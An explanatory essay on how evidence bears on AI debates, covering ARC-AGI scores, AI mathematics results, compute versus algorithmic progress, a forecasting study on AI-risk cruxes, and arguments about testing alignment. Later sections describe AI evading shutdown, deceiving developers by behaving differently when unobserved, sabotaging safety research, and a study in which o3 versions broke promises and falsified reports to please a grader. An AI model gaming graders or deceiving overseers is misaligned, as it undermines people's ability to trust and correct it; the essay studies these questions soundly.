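In March 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. Their foundation, ARC Prize, described it as resistant to brute force and introduced it with the words "Scale is not enough". The released version of o3 scored under 3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, another reasoning model, had scored about 85%.

A high score is evidence of general reasoning only if the puzzles are new to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, says that one set of 120 test puzzles is fully private, but another 120 have passed through the systems of commercial AI companies and could have leaked. It also notes that Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code. Its training data probably included many such puzzles, which would make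 the test less novel than Chollet intended, even if the model had not memorised the answers.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize now describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to unfamiliar surroundings. Early scores were 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and zero for xAI's Grok 4.20, compared with 100% for people. A player that needs ten times as many moves as a capable person earns only about 1% for that level, so these models may have got further in the games than their scores reflect.

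Those four models are now several releases old, but in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between humans and AI. The same month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicted that during 2027 AI would become able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

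Low scores at launch are weak evidence that scaling has reached a limit. ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so models will score low on each new version at first, whether or not scaling is enough. How long models take to reach high scores is more informative. They took five years on ARC-AGI-1 and about one on ARC-AGI-2, which counts against the view that these puzzles need an idea nobody has yet had.

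### Mathematics in 2026

AI's mathematical results are harder to dismiss as practice on a familiar format, because nobody knew the answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By autumn 2026 OpenAI's system had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) adds another AI result, a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

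In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical fellow computer scientists would have said it was time to panic about AI if it solved the Millennium problems. He complains that people now accept each achievement and then name another that would change their minds. The complaint is fair against anyone who said that AI could never do such work. But those sceptics were asking how powerful AI would become, and had made no prediction about whether scaling would get it there.

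The results led Patel to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He does not claim that a system that can prove theorems can do everything, and he says that GPT-6 still cannot edit his videos. But he argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, and that much of AI research is like this. A laboratory can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a deep theory of why. AI that is good at well-defined problems would then be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, and the improvements it found would apply to many kinds of task.

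The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs that ability less.

Patel's argument is weaker on measurement. The critic Cindy Wu told him that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel's main example of a good measure is pretraining loss, but GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss and very different abilities. His more interesting suggestion is to train an AI only on data from before 1700 and see how fast it discovers general relativity. That would test whether current methods can produce a new idea, since the answer could not be in the data. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because too little text from before 1700 may survive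 to train a strong model.

Patel has argued for more than a year that current models lack a basic ability to learn on the job. He now expects AI systems that do AI research to find a way to add it. If they do, current methods would have been enough only because systems built with them found the new idea that was needed, and both sides of the scaling dispute could say they had been right.

Erdil agrees with much of this but gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He says his main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months without any increase in computing power. He puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence does not justify more.

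The proofs do not refute this view. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, recorded in 2025, Erdil had already admitted that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. But *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he also thought agency and common sense would be harder for AI than mathematics or coding. If someone expects AI to succeed at mathematics first, they should think that success about as likely whether or not the other abilities will follow soon, so it is little evidence either way. Erdil's forecast has still changed a lot. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to him that he thought full automation of remote work was another 30 years away.

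### Computing power and algorithms

The models behind these results differed from earlier ones in computing power, data and method all at once. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures improvements in software by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same ability. Suppose that developers use C units of computing power, and that better methods make each unit as useful as A units were with the old methods. Ability then depends on the product, A × C. If C grows fourfold and A sixfold in a year, the product grows 24-fold. Someone who sees only the resulting ability cannot distinguish this from a year in which computing power grew 24-fold and the methods stayed the same.

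Sixfold is a realistic figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put models and tests from different years on a single scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Kaplan, who helped to discover the scaling laws, now says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵, so these much stronger models used at most about five times as much. This is strong evidence against crediting the progress to computing power alone. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need a great deal of it to test new methods.

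OpenAI's published pretraining losses raise the same difficulty. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, rightly treats them as evidence that pretraining still works. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up by using computing power it had left unused. If so, method and scale again changed at the same time.

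Even with complete records, there might be no single correct way to divide the credit between new methods and added computing power, because some methods help more at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the transformer reduced the computing power needed sixfold at about 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at about 10¹⁷. The larger gain required both the new design and the extra computing power.

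Experimenters can do better by changing one thing at a time. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the newer methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent. But they warn that large models may depend less on carefully filtered data, and that better methods may have mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible.

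An experiment that varies only computing power trains a series of models with the same method and source of data, using more computing power for each. It can show how quickly the method improves within the range tested and whether it has stopped improving. It can also compare two methods fairly by giving them the same computing power. But the result depends on the settings held fixed. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from such experiments that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed one four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details such as how the 2020 team had counted computing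 power and tuned its smaller models.

If performance stopped improving as computing power increased, this would show only that one method had reached its limit, and supporters of scaling could blame the settings or the data. Success would be more conclusive, because if a fixed method reached general human-level ability through added computing power alone, nobody could still say that it had needed a further idea. No company is likely to run that experiment, because it would have to spend billions of dollars on the fixed method while ignoring every improvement its researchers had found since.

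## Tests of how dangerous AI is and how hard alignment is

People who disagree about scaling can argue over the same test scores, but those who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity are arguing about something that has not happened. They first need to find an earlier observation on which their predictions differ. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, paid 22 people to look for such an observation (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

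### The search for cruxes

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and two specialists. The other eleven participants were "concerned" researchers who worked on AI safety or knew AI well. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

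The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. The debate also explains little of the change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI risk that spring.

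The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger matter. They concentrated on questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers worked out the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no. They then calculated how much the answer should change each person's estimate of catastrophe on average, and how much closer it should bring the estimates of two people from opposite groups.

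The question that most narrowed the disagreement between participants was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The organisers illustrate the question's value with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

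| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the METR answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two sides start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The organisers put the chance of a yes at 22%, a compromise between the two sides' forecasts, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale they used for scoring, the expected disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

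Even this small gain depends on the compromise. Yael's estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each answer is, must average to Yael's present estimate. The expected gap therefore shrinks only if Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes is too high.

A yes would be weak evidence. On these figures, Yael thinks a yes is about 1.5 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and for Blake this likelihood ratio is 1.1. Blake would need evidence with a ratio of about 150 to reach Yael's present view. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a yes than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried if METR finds nothing.

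Other questions did worse. Of those due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. The organisers expected the answer to this question to widen the disagreement.

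The two groups made very different forecasts of economic growth, but participants disagreed about what rapid growth would imply for the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the median sceptic gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. If such growth occurred, ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The groups predicted different results, as a crucial experiment requires, but their predictions did not follow from their views about catastrophe.

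Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that people may read the same question differently. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial incident that technically meets the definition, so their answers would be about different events.

### A thousand years

The groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer time. The list now included the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being, as well as extinction. These are the median chances that AI would cause at least one of them:

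| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Part of the change comes from the wider list of harms. By 2100, the concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the wider list was less than five times theirs. Extending the period to a thousand years then brought the two groups' totals close together.

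Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that only people would be able to do some important tasks, that robots would lag behind, and that society would hold back some powerful systems.

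This helps explain why the search for cruxes found so little. If sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100, they predict a quiet 2030, which many concerned participants also think likely. The groups also differed in what they would accept as evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous.

### Since 2023

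The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and its wording is open to dispute. A model that rents servers from several companies and restarts itself elsewhere when one copy stops has in a sense evaded shutdown, but breaking into a secure computing centre and hiding there would take far more skill.

Developments since 2023 bear on some of the other questions. That year, the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since solved some of the most famous ones. On a question about AI's skill at forecasting, the concerned median was 33% and the sceptical median 19%. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The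 AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

Both developments surprised most participants, but by their own forecasts, neither should change their views on catastrophe much. The median sceptic had expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% after the development in mathematics and 0.20% after the one in forecasting. The median concerned participant had expected to put it at 20% and 26%.

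In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but it reached that level in 2025. Since nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, this is a reason to doubt their long timelines. It is weaker evidence against their views on danger, because someone who is wrong about how fast AI will improve can still be right that people will keep control of it.

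None of this shows whether the 22 participants have changed their views. The closest later figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which cites experts who gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, but those experts were a separate panel answering a different question. AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to search for better cruxes, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among their remaining challenges. Finding a crux requires these forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another.

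### Testing before it matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that no early test can establish that an alignment method is safe. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they reason that developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to overpower humanity, but the method has to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. To apply results from the weaker AI to the stronger one, developers need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable, and they cannot test that theory until failure would be fatal.

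Their example is a colleague, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first let him rule a small town, but good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still overpower him. Developers might instead trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power. But a method that works on an AI weak enough to be fooled would still be untested on one that can see through the trick.

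Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Newton's mechanics, which passed many tests but gives wrong answers near the speed of light. Before anyone could travel that fast, the warnings were small anomalies such as the drift in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who forbade a near-light-speed mission because of that drift would have been right but seemed absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but think that AI researchers have no comparable theory.

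The untested theory is an auxiliary assumption in Duhem's sense, and nobody can safely check it in advance. The argument is sound against anyone who treats good behaviour in today's models as proof that stronger ones will be safe. Experiments on weak models still have value, since bad behaviour in them would be a warning. The Newtonian example shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens.

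Ajeya Cotra is less pessimistic but faced a related problem. Her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* argued that if companies raced ahead with ordinary training on human feedback, an AI takeover was likely. In a comment on the essay, she admitted that it was hard to name a realistic experiment on current models that would greatly reassure her and that her opponents would also accept as fair. She would worry much less if machine-learning researchers could consistently predict in which direction training falls short of the best solution, but she did not expect them to consider this a fair test. She saw more room for experiments that assume the risk is real and try to reduce it.

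A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains why fairness matters. Scientific institutions try to collect evidence strong enough to persuade people whatever their prior beliefs, and this is slow. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, but scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus. There may be less time with AI. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study newer tools, the design no longer worked because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

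Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had already answered the argument about untested transfer in 2022. He agreed that laboratory models differ from ones that could take over, but pointed out that an alignment method usually relies on particular conditions, such as developers understanding the model's internal workings or the model being unable to tell a test from real use. Developers can check whether these conditions hold for weaker models, then look for methods that have no special reason to fail just when models become dangerous.

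Christiano also described an experiment that comes close to a crucial one. An AI earns rewards for its work, and an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats. The researchers then make the AI more capable, until it could disable the overseer if it tried. If it has behaved well because it shares the overseer's aims, it should continue to behave well. If it has behaved well only because cheating did not increase its reward, it should attack as soon as an attack is likely to succeed, perhaps without a failed attempt first. Christiano thought an attack would persuade the leading companies to slow down. Continued good behaviour would persuade fewer people, because the AI might have recognised the experiment.

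Christiano's reply reduces the untested part of the theory but does not eliminate it. Every test differs from real use, and a car maker can ignore most of the differences between a crash test and a road accident. One difference is especially hard to ignore with AI, because a model that is trying to deceive its developers has a reason to behave differently when it cannot be caught. His proposal works best if developers can establish, while models are still weak, that the models are not trying to deceive anyone.

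More optimistic researchers think developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. They expect progress to be gradual enough that no new model will suddenly be able to take over, and that each well-behaved model can help check a slightly stronger successor. There are plenty of failures to study, and the Planned Obsolescence post mentions thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. But the plan depends on people noticing the failures that matter. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could secretly sabotage the safety research and pass on its aims, without needing to take over itself.

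### Separating the grader from the user

Nobody has found a test that would settle how hard alignment is, but researchers can settle narrower questions about existing models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models try to do what their users and developers want or what will earn a high score. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model trying to score well behaves exactly like one trying to serve people. Bacon looked for crucial instances because possible causes tend to occur together like this, and Højmark and colleagues created such an instance.

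The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents to make it believe that the grader and the users wanted different things. If they had only said so in a prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one of two equally correct styles of Python code and users prefer the other, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies lean towards the style they think the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

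An earlier version of the experiment failed because it taught each copy the preference of only one party. The models often generalized that preference to the other parties, so a model that aimed to please its users could look as if it aimed to please the grader. Teaching opposite preferences removed this ambiguity.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training had not fully changed that.

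They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or European law. The results changed much less between versions when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they had read.

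A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
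|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had put its developers' wishes above the grader's, it would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. It broke the promise far less often there, which rules out that explanation for this version and this task, assuming the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. The late version also mostly kept the promise when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply dishonest. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

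The main auxiliary assumption has some support. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The method also gave sensible results on two models trained by Redwood Research that cheated on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, and the other shifted by 15, compared with 2. But Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check whether the documents had changed the models in other ways.

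The results cover one training run and mostly short programming tasks. They do not show how the released o3 would behave, since it had safety training. They also do not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and those two kinds of model could behave very differently when their work isn't graded. Pessimists about alignment can point out that ordinary training made the problem worse, while optimists can point out that researchers detected it in a model too weak to do much harm.

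The method may also stop working as models improve, because it depends on the model believing the invented documents. A more capable model might realise that someone had planted the belief and hide its preference. If its two copies then behaved alike, researchers could not tell whether it was indifferent to the grader or had recognised the test.
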